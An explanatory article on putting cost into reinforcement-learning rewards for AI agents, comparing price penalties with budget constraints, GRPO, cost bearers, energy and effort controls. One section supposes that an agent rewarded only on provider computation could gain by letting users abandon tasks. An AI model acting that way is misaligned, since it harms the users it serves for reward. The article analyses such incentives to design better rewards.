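# Cost as a penalty or as a constraint in the rewards of AI agents

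## What it means to put cost into an agent's reward

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, calling tools such as a command line or a web search and reading what they return. Each step takes time, while the user waits, and uses tokens (the word fragments that the model reads and writes), which cost money. Some tools also charge per call. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the agent's attempts and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. If the score depends only on success, two successful attempts score the same even if one took longer or cost more.

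A developer who wants an agent to keep costs low can change the training goal in two ways. The penalty formulation subtracts an amount from the agent's score for each unit of cost. The constraint formulation sets a limit on cost and trains the agent to maximize success within that limit.

### How reinforcement learning trains an agent

*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova et al., 2025) describes in detail an agent that fixes bugs in software. The agent receives a bug report and writes a command, such as a search through the files or an edit to a few lines. The computer runs the command and returns the output. The agent can see the whole exchange so far when it writes its next command. This repeats until the agent submits a patch, its proposed change to the code. One complete attempt, from the bug report to the last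 action, is called a rollout.

An agent chooses its next action according to its policy, π(a | h), which is the probability of action a given the history h of earlier commands and outputs. An action is a string of tokens, so its probability is the product of the token probabilities, which a language model already computes. Training changes these probabilities by changing the model's parameters.

The task reward, R, comes at the end of the rollout and is 1 for success and 0 for failure. For a coding agent, the scoring can be strict. In *Li²SAO* (2026), a recent training method, the scoring program applies the patch to a fresh copy of the code, restores the protected test files and runs the tests. R is 1 only if every test that the bug had broken now passes and every test that passed before still does, so a patch that repairs nine out of ten broken tests earns 0.

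A lone 1 or 0 is hard to interpret, because a success on an easy bug means less than a success on a hard one. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems, deals with this by comparing several attempts at the same task. It samples a group of rollouts, scores each one, and computes an advantage for rollout i:

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

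Training then makes every token in a rollout with a positive advantage more likely and every token in one with a negative advantage less likely. An older method, PPO, needs a second model, typically about as large as the first, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average instead. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question. Agents' rollouts are longer and more expensive to run, so the groups tend to be smaller. Golubev and colleagues sampled ten per bug, and *SWE-Master* (2026), another bug-fixing agent, used four. Training with small groups can still improve an agent a lot. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard test set of 500 real bugs, reinforcement learning raised the share that Golubev and colleagues' agent solved from about 20% to 39%.

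### Why a $0.50 fix and a $50 fix earn the same

Suppose the agent makes four attempts at one bug. Two succeed, costing $0.50 and $50, and two fail, costing $2 and $6. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The $50 success gets the same advantage as the $0.50 success, and so does every token in it, including those in any detours that made it expensive. The $6 failure also gets the same advantage as the $2 failure.

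If all four attempts succeed, the agent learns nothing from them, because each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *RePO* (2025) points out this weakness of GRPO, and Golubev and colleagues drop such rollouts. But when all four succeed at different costs, the group is ideal for teaching the agent to reduce cost, because success is not in question.

The hundredfold gap between two successes is exaggerated for clarity, but real gaps are still large enough to matter. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times on each bug in SWE-bench Verified. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and at the extreme, two runs on the same bug differed by a factor of 30 in tokens. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports a smaller spread, a factor of 1.34, when an agent repeats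 a task from an identical description. Much of the extra spending in the study by Bai and colleagues looks like waste, because accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off, while the more expensive runs repeatedly opened and edited the same files.

A reward that ignores cost can even push the policy towards more expensive behaviour. If a more expensive way of working succeeds even slightly more often, its rollouts will on average have higher advantages, and training will move the policy towards it however much more it costs. Something like this may have happened in *SWE-Master*, where the number of turns per rollout gradually increased during training as the reward rose. *SWE-Master* also reports that early in training about 20% of rollouts ran out of tokens or turns, often because the agent kept writing and rewriting tests without submitting anything. About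 24% of those unfinished rollouts already contained a working fix.

Some features of ordinary training do discourage long runs. A hard limit on turns or tokens penalizes rollouts that hit it, but doesn't affect those that stop just short. Many textbook formulations include a discount factor, a number γ below 1 that multiplies the reward once for every step before it arrives, so each extra step implicitly reduces the value of a success. The averaging inside the algorithm can also affect length. *DeepSeekMath* divides each answer's contribution by its length, which, according to *SWE-Master*, favours short correct answers and long wrong ones. None of these deliberately sets how much a dollar is worth. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, remove both the discount and the length division, so that any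 pressure to finish early has to come from the cost terms they are studying. Their comparison agent, which trains on success alone, often overruns its stated budget.

Some developers already put a little cost into the reward. *SWE-Master* gives half a point for a working fix from a rollout that ran out of time, turns or tokens. Golubev and colleagues leave the reward unchanged up to a threshold number of steps, then deduct an amount that grows linearly to a full point at the maximum number of steps. A success on the last permitted step therefore scores 0, the same as a quick failure. Formulating cost as a penalty or a constraint makes explicit how much a slow fix is worth.

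### A price or a budget

Let C be the cost of a rollout: the sum of what its steps use up, in one stated unit such as dollars, seconds, tokens or tool calls. A failed rollout has a cost as well. Write E[...] for the average over many tasks and many rollouts. The penalty formulation is then

maximise E[R − λC]

where λ is the price, the amount of reward that one unit of cost takes away. The constraint formulation is

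maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ B

where B is the budget. This version limits the average cost, so a single rollout may exceed B if others stay far enough below it. Stricter versions limit every rollout, or the share of rollouts that overspend.

Designers need different knowledge to choose λ and B. λ is an exchange rate between success and money, so setting λ = 0.01 per dollar means being willing to spend up to $100 for one more success. B is just an amount of money. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of training environments for safer robots, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. With a penalty, the designer fixes the fine at the start, and if trips pay well enough, the car may do best by driving recklessly and paying the fines. With a constraint, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure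 raises the fine, called a Lagrange multiplier, until the car meets it. OpenAI preferred the constraint because people find it easier to name the outcome they want than the trade-off that would produce it. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, also objected to fixed penalties because developers have to find them by slow trial and error, and a penalty that suits one simulated robot can ruin another's performance.

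That argument is fairly strong for collisions but less obvious for money. A company may know what a repaired bug is worth to it without having a particular monthly spending total in mind.

Setting a price of λ = 0.01 per dollar changes what the agent learns from the small group above. The two successes now score 0.995 and 0.50, the two failures score −0.02 and −0.06, and the mean is about 0.35. The cheap success is 0.64 above the mean and the expensive one only 0.15 above it, so training still reinforces both, but it reinforces the cheap one about four times as strongly.

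When every rollout in a group succeeds, the scores differ only through λC, so their standard deviation is proportional to λ, and GRPO's division by it cancels λ out. A penalty of one cent per dollar would then have the same effect on training as a penalty of fifty cents. Lamb and colleagues and *SWE-Master* both leave out the division, for other reasons, and without it the size of the penalty affects the training signal.

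The constraint formulation comes from older mathematics based on the Markov decision process, the standard model of decisions made over time. The process has a set of states and actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each action in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. For the bug-fixing agent, the state is everything on the computer, including files and running programs. The agent sees only the outputs of its commands, so specialists call its decision process "partially observable".

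A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more cost functions, each with a limit. The problem is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected costs stay within the limits. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives an equivalent definition with several reward functions, one to maximise and the others to keep above thresholds. A budget of B dollars fits that form if each dollar spent counts as a reward of −1 and the threshold is −B.

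The standard treatment is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Its publisher, Routledge, describes it as a study of a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput. The typical setting was telecommunications. Altman explains in *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks* that one network carries voice, video and data, which each need different bounds on delay and loss.

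The choice between a penalty and a constraint reflects a disagreement of principle. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which on a narrow reading holds that a single reward function is enough for any problem we might want an agent to solve. A penalty fits that idea because it combines success and cost into one number, while a constraint keeps them separate.

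### A bug-fixing agent with four options

A small invented example shows which choice is best under each formulation. For each bug, the agent can do nothing or work in one of three ways: Quick, Standard or Thorough. In Quick, it reads the report and patches the most likely spot. In Standard, it also reproduces the bug and runs the tests, and in Thorough, it explores the surrounding code and writes new tests.

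| Option | Success rate | Average cost | Extra success per extra dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0% | $0 | – |
| Quick | 60% | $0.50 | 1.2 |
| Standard | 80% | $1.50 | 0.2 |
| Thorough | 90% | $4.00 | 0.04 |

The last column compares each option with the one above it. Standard fixes 20 more bugs in a hundred than Quick and costs $1.00 more per bug attempted, so each extra dollar buys 0.20 ÷ 1.00 = 0.2 of a success. Thorough fixes another 10 in a hundred for an extra $2.50 per attempt, which gives 0.10 ÷ 2.50 = 0.04. The inverse of each figure is the cost of one additional repaired bug, which is about $0.83 with Quick, $5 for the step up to Standard and $25 for the step up to Thorough. Thorough's average cost per repaired bug is only $4.44, far below $25, because it combines the cheap early repairs with the expensive last ones.

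An agent that maximises success alone always picks Thorough, and would still do so if Thorough succeeded on 80.1% of bugs instead of 90%.

The falling returns in the table have some support in practice. In *SWE-Master*, raising the limit on turns from 25 to 150 let the agent solve many more bugs, but the gains flattened out beyond about 125 turns. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy was flat among more expensive runs, however, so the table should not be read too literally. A run can be expensive because the agent is being careful or because it is stuck, and only a careful run resembles "Thorough". The table includes "Do nothing" because agents can choose to stop, though they seem to be bad at doing so. The eight models generally used more tokens on the 100 bugs that none of them fixed than on the 230 that they all fixed, and one of them, Kimi-K2, used about two million more per bug.

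The example also treats every bug as equally hard, whereas a good agent would recognise an easy one and use Quick. A policy can still mix the options. One that uses Quick on half the bugs and Standard on the other half succeeds 70% of the time at an average cost of $1.00.

Whoever trains this agent has to settle several things, roughly in this order:

1. What goes into C, and who bears it. The $4.00 for Thorough might cover the model's tokens and leave out the hour that a programmer spends waiting.
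2. Whether to write that cost as a price or as a budget.
3. The number itself. For a price, that means deciding what a repaired bug is worth. For a budget, it also means deciding whether the limit applies to the average, to every bug or to the share of bugs that run over.
4. How to train the agent so that it actually responds to the price or keeps to the budget.
5. How to test, on bugs the agent has not seen before, whether it spends well.

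## Listing the costs and who bears them

In both formulations C is one number, but the costs of running an agent fall on different people. A programmer who asks for a bug fix pays for tokens and waits for the result. The company that runs the model pays for chips and electricity. People who live near the power station may also bear costs, such as pollution, even if they have no interest in the bug fix. Training teaches the agent to reduce only the costs included in C, so a cost that the designer leaves out can grow while C falls.

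| Cost | Who pays | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens and paid tools | The user, or a developer who charges users a flat fee | Dollars |
| Waiting | The user | Seconds from request to result |
| Computation | The company that runs the model | Tokens processed, or processor time |
| Energy | Whoever runs the hardware, with pollution falling on third parties | Joules or kilowatt-hours |

### The user's money

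Companies that sell access to a model through an API, an interface for other programs, usually charge by the token. They charge more for output (the text the model writes, including reasoning the user may never see) than for input (the text it reads). The user's bill for a rollout is the number of tokens of each kind times its price, plus any fees for tools.

A plain token count is a poor substitute for that bill. An agent sends its history back to the model with every call, so nearly everything the model processes is input. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) reports that the median request from GitHub Copilot's coding agent had 68,000 input tokens and 247 output tokens. About 93% of the input was cached, meaning the provider had kept the results of processing it for an earlier request, so only about 5,000 tokens needed new processing. Providers often charge much less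 for cached input, so a count that treats all 68,247 tokens alike can give a badly wrong estimate of the price.

Resending the history also makes long rollouts disproportionately expensive. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran software tasks at different effort settings, which tell a model how much computation to use. As GPT-5.6-sol's average number of calls roughly doubled, from 14.7 to 28.4, its average input charge rose to about three and a half times as much, from $0.17 to $0.60.

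Prices differ between tools and change over time. *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao et al., 2025) trained a small model to solve problems by calling search engines, code interpreters and larger models. It converted token use to dollars at API prices, and varied the price list between training tasks to teach the small model to respond to prices instead of memorising which tool was cheap.

The total bill can rise even when the price per token falls. *Energy per Successful Goal* (Panigrahy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) cites Uber, whose price per token halved over a year while its token use grew by 450%. Uber used up its annual AI budget within months.

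A user with a flat subscription pays nothing extra for a longer rollout and only has to wait longer. The company that sells the subscription pays the extra cost.

### The user's waiting time

Sun and colleagues put a dollar figure on waiting by adding the user's wages to the API bill:

full cost = API charges + w × N ÷ (3600 × r)

w is an hourly wage, N is the number of tokens the model generates (including hidden reasoning), and r is the number it generates per second. N ÷ r is the generation time in seconds, and dividing by 3600 converts it to hours. The value used for w was $33.54, the mean hourly wage across all occupations in the United States.

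At its highest tested effort setting, GPT-5.6-sol cost an average of $1.24 in API charges on tasks that it solved at every setting. About six minutes of waiting, valued at $33.54 an hour, added $3.38, or 73% of the $4.62 total. At software developers' mean wage of $71.20 an hour, the same wait would cost about $7.18 and bring the total to $8.42. Across the agent tasks and settings that Sun and colleagues compared, waiting made up 58% to 98% of the full cost.

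The calculation assumes that the user can do nothing else while the model is generating, which overstates the loss for someone who starts the agent and goes to a meeting. If this user lost only 37% of the waiting time, the lost time would be worth about as much as the API charge. However, the formula leaves out time spent reading the prompt, queueing for a processor and running tools, and Sun and colleagues point out that switching between tasks does harm of its own, including stress and worse work afterwards. A designer has to estimate how much of the waiting time the user actually loses, which may be almost none for an overnight job.

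The choice of best option can easily depend on the estimate. Suppose the bug-fixing agent from the earlier example takes 15 minutes with Standard and an hour with Thorough. If a programmer earning $33.54 an hour sits and waits, the 45 extra minutes add about $25 to every attempt, which raises the cost of each additional repaired bug from the earlier $25 to about $277.

Tools take time without producing any tokens. Zhang (2026), in *MyAG*, timed the actions of a web-browsing agent. On average, scrolling took 1.00 second, clicking 3.66 seconds and a deliberate wait 7.82 seconds. Scrolls made up 29% of the actions but only 11% of the action time, so a fixed cost per tool call would overstate the time they take. Still, browser actions took only about 14% of the total time under the simplest strategy, and model calls took most of the rest. The number of generated tokens is therefore a fair first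 estimate of waiting time for that agent. It would be a worse estimate for a coding agent that runs a slow test suite after every edit.

### Elapsed time when agents work in parallel

Adding up steps overstates the wait when several agents work at once. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, describes a main agent that learns to split a task among subagents. The developers measured its elapsed time in "critical steps":

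critical steps = sum over stages of (main agent's steps + steps of the longest-running subagent)

Suppose the main agent takes one step to start three subagents, which need 4, 6 and 10 steps, and then one step to combine their answers. The agents take 22 total steps but only 12 critical steps, because the shorter branches finish while the longest one is still running. The developers limited critical steps rather than total steps in both training and evaluation, which rewards dividing the work in a way that shortens the longest branch. They report that the parallel system cut waiting time by up to a factor of 4.5 compared with a single agent.

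Critical steps measure only the user's time. A fourth subagent that needs 9 steps would raise the total to 31 but leave the critical steps at 12, even if its work were useless. The user would pay for 9 more steps without waiting any longer. The measure also counts every step as equally long, although a step may be a one-second scroll or a long test run.

### The provider's computation

The provider's bill differs from the user's even when both depend on tokens. Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows*, write them as two separate costs:

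user cost = price per token × output tokens

provider cost = computing cost per token × (reasoning tokens + output tokens)

If a model writes 9,000 tokens of reasoning and a 1,000-token answer, the provider computes 10,000 tokens and the user pays for 1,000. The user then has no financial reason to want less reasoning. Many providers now charge for reasoning tokens, as Sun and colleagues note, so the gap between tokens computed and tokens paid for is narrower for API customers than in this example. It is wider for subscribers, who don't pay per token. Neither formula includes input tokens, which made up almost all of the tokens in the Copilot requests.

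The computing cost per token is not constant either. A server can batch requests, processing several together and sharing much of the work between them. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured a server's electricity use as requests arrived faster. Energy per output token fell from 2,955 millijoules at one request per second to 920 at sixteen. The same rollout can therefore cost the provider much less on a busy server than on a quiet one, while the user's bill stays the same.

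### How a provider can gain by slowing its service

The provider pays for computation and the user spends time waiting, so a choice that saves money for one can take more time from the other, and vice versa. *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (Mahmood, 2026) analyses this conflict as a game between a subscriber and a provider that sends each request to either a standard model or a slower reasoning model. When an attempt fails, the user can try again or give up. Giving up costs the provider P, the expected loss of revenue from users who cancel their subscriptions.

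One model is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose each attempt costs the provider $0.10 in computing and succeeds half the time. A user who keeps trying needs two attempts on average, so the provider spends $0.20 per task. If the user gives up after one failure, the provider spends $0.10 on the attempt and loses P half the time. With P at $0.05, that comes to $0.125. More generally, with computing cost c and success probability p, the provider prefers users to give up when

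c + (1 − p)P < c ÷ p, which simplifies to P < c ÷ p

The provider can make users give up by slowing the service. If a finished task is worth $1.00 to the user and each attempt succeeds half the time, an attempt is worth $0.50 on average. When waiting for an attempt costs the user $0.20, it is worth trying until the task is finished, and the user gains $0.60 per task after an average of two attempts. If the provider slows the model until the wait costs slightly more than $0.50, another attempt is no longer worthwhile. The provider saves $0.075 and the user loses about $0.60.

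Mahmood shows that slowing the service can benefit the provider when P is below the computing cost per success of both models. A milder conflict between provider and user can arise without deliberate delay. If both models are worth the user's time, the provider prefers the one with the lower computing cost per success, while the user prefers the one with the shorter wait per success. They agree only if the same model is lower on both measures.

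This is a mathematical result, not evidence that any provider does it. The game assumes that users know how requests are routed and how often each model succeeds, and that a second attempt is no more likely to work than the first. Mahmood suggests several ways to remove the incentive, such as having the provider offer guarantees or letting users choose the model. Users who cancel readily also remove the incentive by raising P.

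An agent's reward can create the same incentive. If C contains only the provider's computation, a rollout that ends early because the user lost patience has a low C. The abandoned task scores 0, but if the penalty on computation is large enough, the agent can still get a higher total reward than it would by finishing the task.

### Energy and its effects on third parties

The API provider pays for electricity and recovers the expense through token prices, so adding the electricity bill to the user's API charges would count it twice. An agent that runs on the user's own device drains the user's battery instead. *AgentStop* (2026), which studies such agents, cites measurements in which a small model on an iPhone 14 Pro used about 0.1% of the battery to write 60 to 80 words. Electricity use also causes emissions and strains the grid. These harms fall on other people, and token prices may not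 cover them.

Luo and colleagues measured the energy used by a bug-fixing agent, running a 27-billion-parameter model on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified on a server with two graphics processors (GPUs). The agent used an average of about 2,989 kilojoules (0.83 kilowatt-hours) per task. The server drew 1,406 watts on average, which implies about 35 minutes per task. The agent used 63 times as much energy per output token as the same server did when answering sixteen chat requests per second, because it ran one request at a time, had to process a growing history, and kept the server drawing power while its commands ran. A commercial provider that batches many agents' requests should use less energy per task, so 0.83 kilowatt-hours is not a typical figure for all coding agents.

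Generating 0.83 kilowatt-hours of electricity does roughly $0.07 of harm to others, assuming the grid emits 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour and the designer values the damage from a tonne at $200. That is much less than the $1.24 of API charges and $3.38 of waiting in the earlier example, though those figures come from a different model and different tasks. Adding emissions to C at that price would change an agent's behaviour very little. The total across many users could still matter, as Panigrahy and colleagues cite a projection that data centres' electricity use will more than double by 2030.

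Measured energy use depends heavily on which equipment the meter covers. Luo and colleagues found that measuring only the GPUs left out 41–45% of the server's energy. Panigrahy and colleagues quote Google's figures for a median Gemini prompt, which are 0.24 watt-hours for the whole serving system and 0.10 for the active processors alone. In their own experiments, metering only the agent's program captured about 5% of the energy, because the model ran in a separate program on the GPU.

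The figure should also include failed attempts. In one example from Panigrahy and colleagues, an agent failed twice at a reasoning problem and finished on the third try. The three attempts used 487 joules, about three times the energy of the last attempt. To include tasks that never succeed, the researchers divide the average energy per task by the success rate. Ranking models by this measure instead of energy per task changed the best choice in 6 of 14 rankings, because some models used little energy but often gave wrong answers.

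Token counts can mislead about energy use. *Long Live the Librarian!* (2026) compared three software agents, and the one that used the fewest tokens in total consumed the most energy. Quantisation, which stores a model's parameters with fewer bits, generally reduces the energy per token. But *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) found that agents running quantised models sometimes needed so many more tokens that they used up to 3.5 times as much energy per completed task. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) found that a multi-agent set-up did not use the least energy in any of 15 combinations of task and hardware.

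Rewards that include energy do exist, but the clearest published example trains a router, not an agent that works over many steps. Siddiqui, Rojas and colleagues (2026), in *Measured Joules, Learned Routes*, trained a small model to choose which of nine language models should answer a question. They measured the GPU energy of every model on every question and used the reward

2 − λz for a correct answer, and −1 for a wrong one

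where z is the chosen model's energy rank for that question, scaled from 0 for the cheapest to 1 for the most expensive. With four models that use 85, 95, 280 and 3,800 joules, the values of z are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The step from 85 to 95 joules therefore costs as much reward as the step from 280 to 3,800. Every wrong answer scores the same, however much energy it used.

The best-known version of their router answered 60.9% of test questions correctly at 1,692 joules each, while UniRoute, an existing router, reached 61.8% at 2,192 joules. Sending every question to one mid-sized model, with no routing, was more accurate than either router and used less energy, reaching 64.0% at 282 joules, although that model did poorly on one of the seven test sets.

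For agents that work over many steps, the nearest equivalent is the constraint in *ProgRouter* (2026), which assigns the steps of a multi-agent task to different models under a long-run average energy budget, set at 4,800 joules in one configuration. It counts only GPU energy and treats the rest of the computer as negligible, which is hard to reconcile with the 41–45% that Luo and colleagues measured on their server. The reward in *ToolOrchestra* has separate terms for dollars and elapsed time but none for energy. No published reward for training a multi-step agent appears to include measured energy.

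### Converting time and mistakes into dollars

A designer who wants a single C needs an exchange rate for everything that is not already money. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, propose a reward for each query that is the negative of its total cost:

r = −(C + λ_L × L + λ_E × error + λ_A × abstention)

In the formula, C is only the dollar cost of processing the query, and L is the waiting time. "Error" is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 otherwise, and "abstention" is 1 if the system declines to answer. The three prices are what the organisation deploying the system would pay to save one second, avoid one error or avoid one abstention.

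The rollout that costs $1.24 and involves six minutes of waiting has a reward of −4.62 if its result is correct. If a wrong patch would cost the company $100, a wrong result has a reward of −104.62. Suppose that handing the bug back to a programmer costs $20, plus $0.86 for the agent's initial look at it. Attempting the repair is then better on average only if the chance of a wrong patch is below about 16%. If the reward left out the cost of abstaining, it would treat an honest refusal as free.

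If the agent always answers and money is the only cost besides errors, this reward gives the same ranking of policies as the earlier R − λC with λ = 1 ÷ λ_E, because dividing the reward by λ_E does not change the ranking. A $100 mistake therefore gives λ = 0.01, the price in the earlier example.

Different uses can justify very different prices for mistakes and delays. Zellinger and Thomson suggest that a mistake in a hospital's medical notes might cost more than $100 and a minute's delay only $1. An online shop might lose only $1 from a bad search result but lose customers over a delay of a tenth of a second. In their tests on difficult mathematics problems, reasoning models became the better choice once a mistake cost more than $0.01 if waiting was free, or more than $10 if waiting cost $10 a minute.

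Their estimate for medical diagnosis shows whose willingness to pay such a price reflects. They take an average malpractice payout of $500,000 and multiply it by the chance that a diagnostic error leads to a lawsuit:

$500,000 × (2/3 × 1/100,000) ÷ (1/100) ≈ $333

The 2/3 is the share of lawsuits that follow a real error, 1/100,000 is the chance of a lawsuit per diagnosis, and 1/100 is the chance of an error. Together they imply one lawsuit for every 1,500 errors. The other 1,499 patients may suffer serious harm, but the price leaves that harm out because the hospital does not pay for it.

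### One total or a budget for each bearer

Putting every cost in dollars lets the agent make consistent trade-offs, but it also lets the agent move costs from one person to another. Suppose it can save the provider $1.00 of computation by making the user wait another 90 seconds. If the user's time is valued at $33.54 an hour, the wait costs $0.84, so the total cost falls by $0.16 and the reward goes up. The user is still $0.84 worse off unless the provider passes on some of the saving. An agent that prices waiting at each user's own wage will also work harder to save a well-paid user's time than a poorly paid one's. Sun and colleagues used the average wage across all occupations to avoid assuming who the user was.

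Separate budgets keep such transfers within limits that the designer sets. Yang and Zhu, for example, maximise reliability under one limit on waiting time and another on the user's spending. In their model, both depend on the number of output tokens, so only the tighter limit matters. If the language model writes 50 tokens per second, a 60-second limit allows 3,000 tokens, while a spending limit of $0.06 at $10 per million tokens allows 6,000. Doubling the spending limit would therefore change nothing. The agent also has no reason to spend less than the limit, even when it could do so without losing reliability. A designer who sets a budget for each bearer has to choose several limits, and may find that only one of them affects behaviour.

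It seems reasonable to add up costs that fall on the same person and to set separate limits on costs that fall on others. A user can say how much an hour of waiting is worth in money, since the user bears both costs, but has no particular authority to accept pollution of a neighbour's air in exchange for a faster bug fix. Su and colleagues take a step in this direction by letting the user's stated preferences set the weights on dollars and time. However, they rescale each cost within a batch of rollouts, so that the lowest gets 1 and the highest gets 0. In a batch that ranges from $0.10 to $0.20, saving ten cents raises the score from 0 to 1, while in a batch that ranges from $1 to $5, the same increase requires saving four dollars. The same preference therefore gives a dollar a different weight in different batches.

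Whichever approach the designer chooses, the training system should log dollars, seconds, processed tokens and energy separately for every rollout. If it stores only the combined total, nobody can later check whether an agent lowered that total by doing less work or by making its users wait.

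## Writing cost as a penalty and setting the price

Once the designer has a single number for cost, the simplest way to use it is to subtract it from the reward. At a price of λ per dollar, the average score of each of the bug-fixing agent's four options is its success rate minus λ times its average cost.

| Option | Average score | λ = 0.02 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
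| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** is beaten by Quick | **0** |
| Quick | 0.60 − 0.50λ | 0.59 | 0.55 | **0.35** | −0.15 |
| Standard | 0.80 − 1.50λ | 0.77 | **0.65** | 0.05 | −1.45 |
| Thorough | 0.90 − 4.00λ | **0.82** | 0.50 | −1.10 | −5.10 |

At λ = 0.02 the best choice is Thorough, at 0.1 it is Standard, at 0.5 it is Quick, and at 1.5 the agent does best by leaving the bug alone. The switch from Thorough to Standard comes where their scores are equal:

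0.90 − 4.00λ = 0.80 − 1.50λ, so λ = 0.10 ÷ 2.50 = 0.04

The same calculation for the other neighbouring pairs gives 0.2 and 1.2. The agent should use Thorough when the penalty per dollar is below 0.04, Standard from 0.04 to 0.2, and Quick from 0.2 to 1.2, and make no attempt above 1.2. These thresholds are the values of extra success per extra dollar in the original table of options, and they correspond to valuing a repaired bug at $25, $5 and $0.83.

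A rough estimate of the bug's value is often good enough. A company that puts it at $6 gets the same agent as one that puts it at $24. Near a threshold, a small change in the price can cut the success rate from 90% to 80%. This may alarm anyone watching the results, but little is lost on balance because the savings nearly offset the lost repairs. At λ = 0.04 they offset them exactly, and both options score 0.74.

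If p(c) is the agent's chance of success after spending c, and λ is the price per unit of cost, the agent maximises p(c) − λc. It keeps spending until the next unit would raise its chance of success by less than λ, so the best stopping point is where the slope of p equals λ. This rule assumes that returns fall as spending rises. If the agent must spend a dollar installing software before it can make any progress, it has to weigh the combined cost of the installation and the work that follows against the resulting chance of success.

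Even when the price is the same for every task, an agent that can judge difficulty will spend more on bugs where extra work helps, and little on trivial or hopeless ones.

### The effort penalty in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash

Training builds a fixed price into the model. If the company later decides that a repaired bug is worth $50 instead of $10, an agent trained at λ = 0.1 will keep using Standard until someone retrains it. DeepSeek (2026), a Chinese AI developer, avoided this problem in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash by training at several prices and letting the user choose one. DeepSeek has offered the model commercially with this control since September 2026.

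A line in the model's instructions gives an effort level b between 1 and 100. During training, the model attempts each task several times at each of a few levels, and each attempt loses

deduction = the smaller of C_max and k(b) × ℓ ÷ L_norm

where ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens, L_norm is a reference length and C_max is the largest permitted deduction. The coefficient k falls exponentially as the requested effort rises:

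k(b) = k₀ × exp(−(b − b_min) ÷ τ)

Here b_min is the lowest effort level used in training, k₀ is the coefficient at that level, and τ sets how fast the coefficient falls as effort rises. Each increase of τ in effort divides the coefficient by e, about 2.72. The penalty per reasoning token, λ in the penalty formulation, is k(b) ÷ L_norm.

For illustration, let k be 0.4 at effort 50, with τ = 25 and L_norm = 20,000. A response with 10,000 reasoning tokens then loses 0.20 at effort 50, 0.07 at effort 75 and 0.03 at effort 100. With a cap of 0.5, a response at effort 50 reaches the largest deduction at 25,000 tokens, and further tokens don't lower its reward. But as long as the cap is below 1, even the longest success scores more than an immediate failure.

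DeepSeek compares each attempt only with others at the same effort level, by subtracting that subgroup's mean reward. Otherwise, low-effort attempts would look bad merely because their cost is penalized at a higher rate.

An appendix to DeepSeek's technical report explains the exponential. It assumes that the benefit of more reasoning also falls exponentially, so that the next token adds about a × exp(−ℓ ÷ s) to the chance of solving the problem. The constants a and s depend on the problem. The model should stop where this benefit equals the price:

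a × exp(−ℓ ÷ s) = k(b) ÷ L_norm

Taking logarithms gives the preferred length:

ℓ* = s × ln(a × L_norm ÷ k₀) + (s ÷ τ) × (b − b_min)

Length therefore rises linearly with effort. If s is 10,000 tokens and τ is 25, each extra point of effort adds 400 tokens. Moving the control from 50 to 60 adds as many tokens as moving it from 80 to 90, which makes the control easy to use.

DeepSeek calls this a local approximation and lists reasons why real lengths may differ. For example, the effort instruction can change the model's strategy directly, and agents take different numbers of turns. The derivation also fails once a response reaches the cap.

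The measured lengths did not rise linearly with effort. Raising effort from 25 to 100 took about 2.5 times as many output tokens, so if the rise were linear, a response at effort 70 would use about 76% of the tokens used at effort 100. DeepSeek reports that responses at efforts of 60 to 80 used less than half, and that the last step up to 100 made agents' rollouts 1.6 to 1.8 times as long.

| Test | Success at effort 25 | Success at effort 100 |
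|---|---|---|
| Average of eight reasoning tests | 67.1% | 76.3% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 66.0% | 74.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 82.4% | 90.6% |

Most of the improvement came by the time effort reached 60–80. The public service offers low (effort 50), high (75) and max (100) tiers. Going by DeepSeek's figures, max isn't worth the extra tokens for everyday work. Effort also affects agents less consistently than these averages suggest. DeepSeek tried three scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) on the two agent tests. Token use rose with effort in all six combinations, but in most of them success levelled off or dipped at some intermediate settings.

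DeepSeek presents the penalty as a way to control the trade-off between cost and quality without a hard token budget. The model can then use more tokens on harder tasks. At effort 25, it averaged 4,600 tokens per problem on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, and 29,100 on the much harder MathArena Apex. A budget that suited AIME would have cut off most of the work on Apex. But a user who picks "low" has no guarantee of what any one request will cost.

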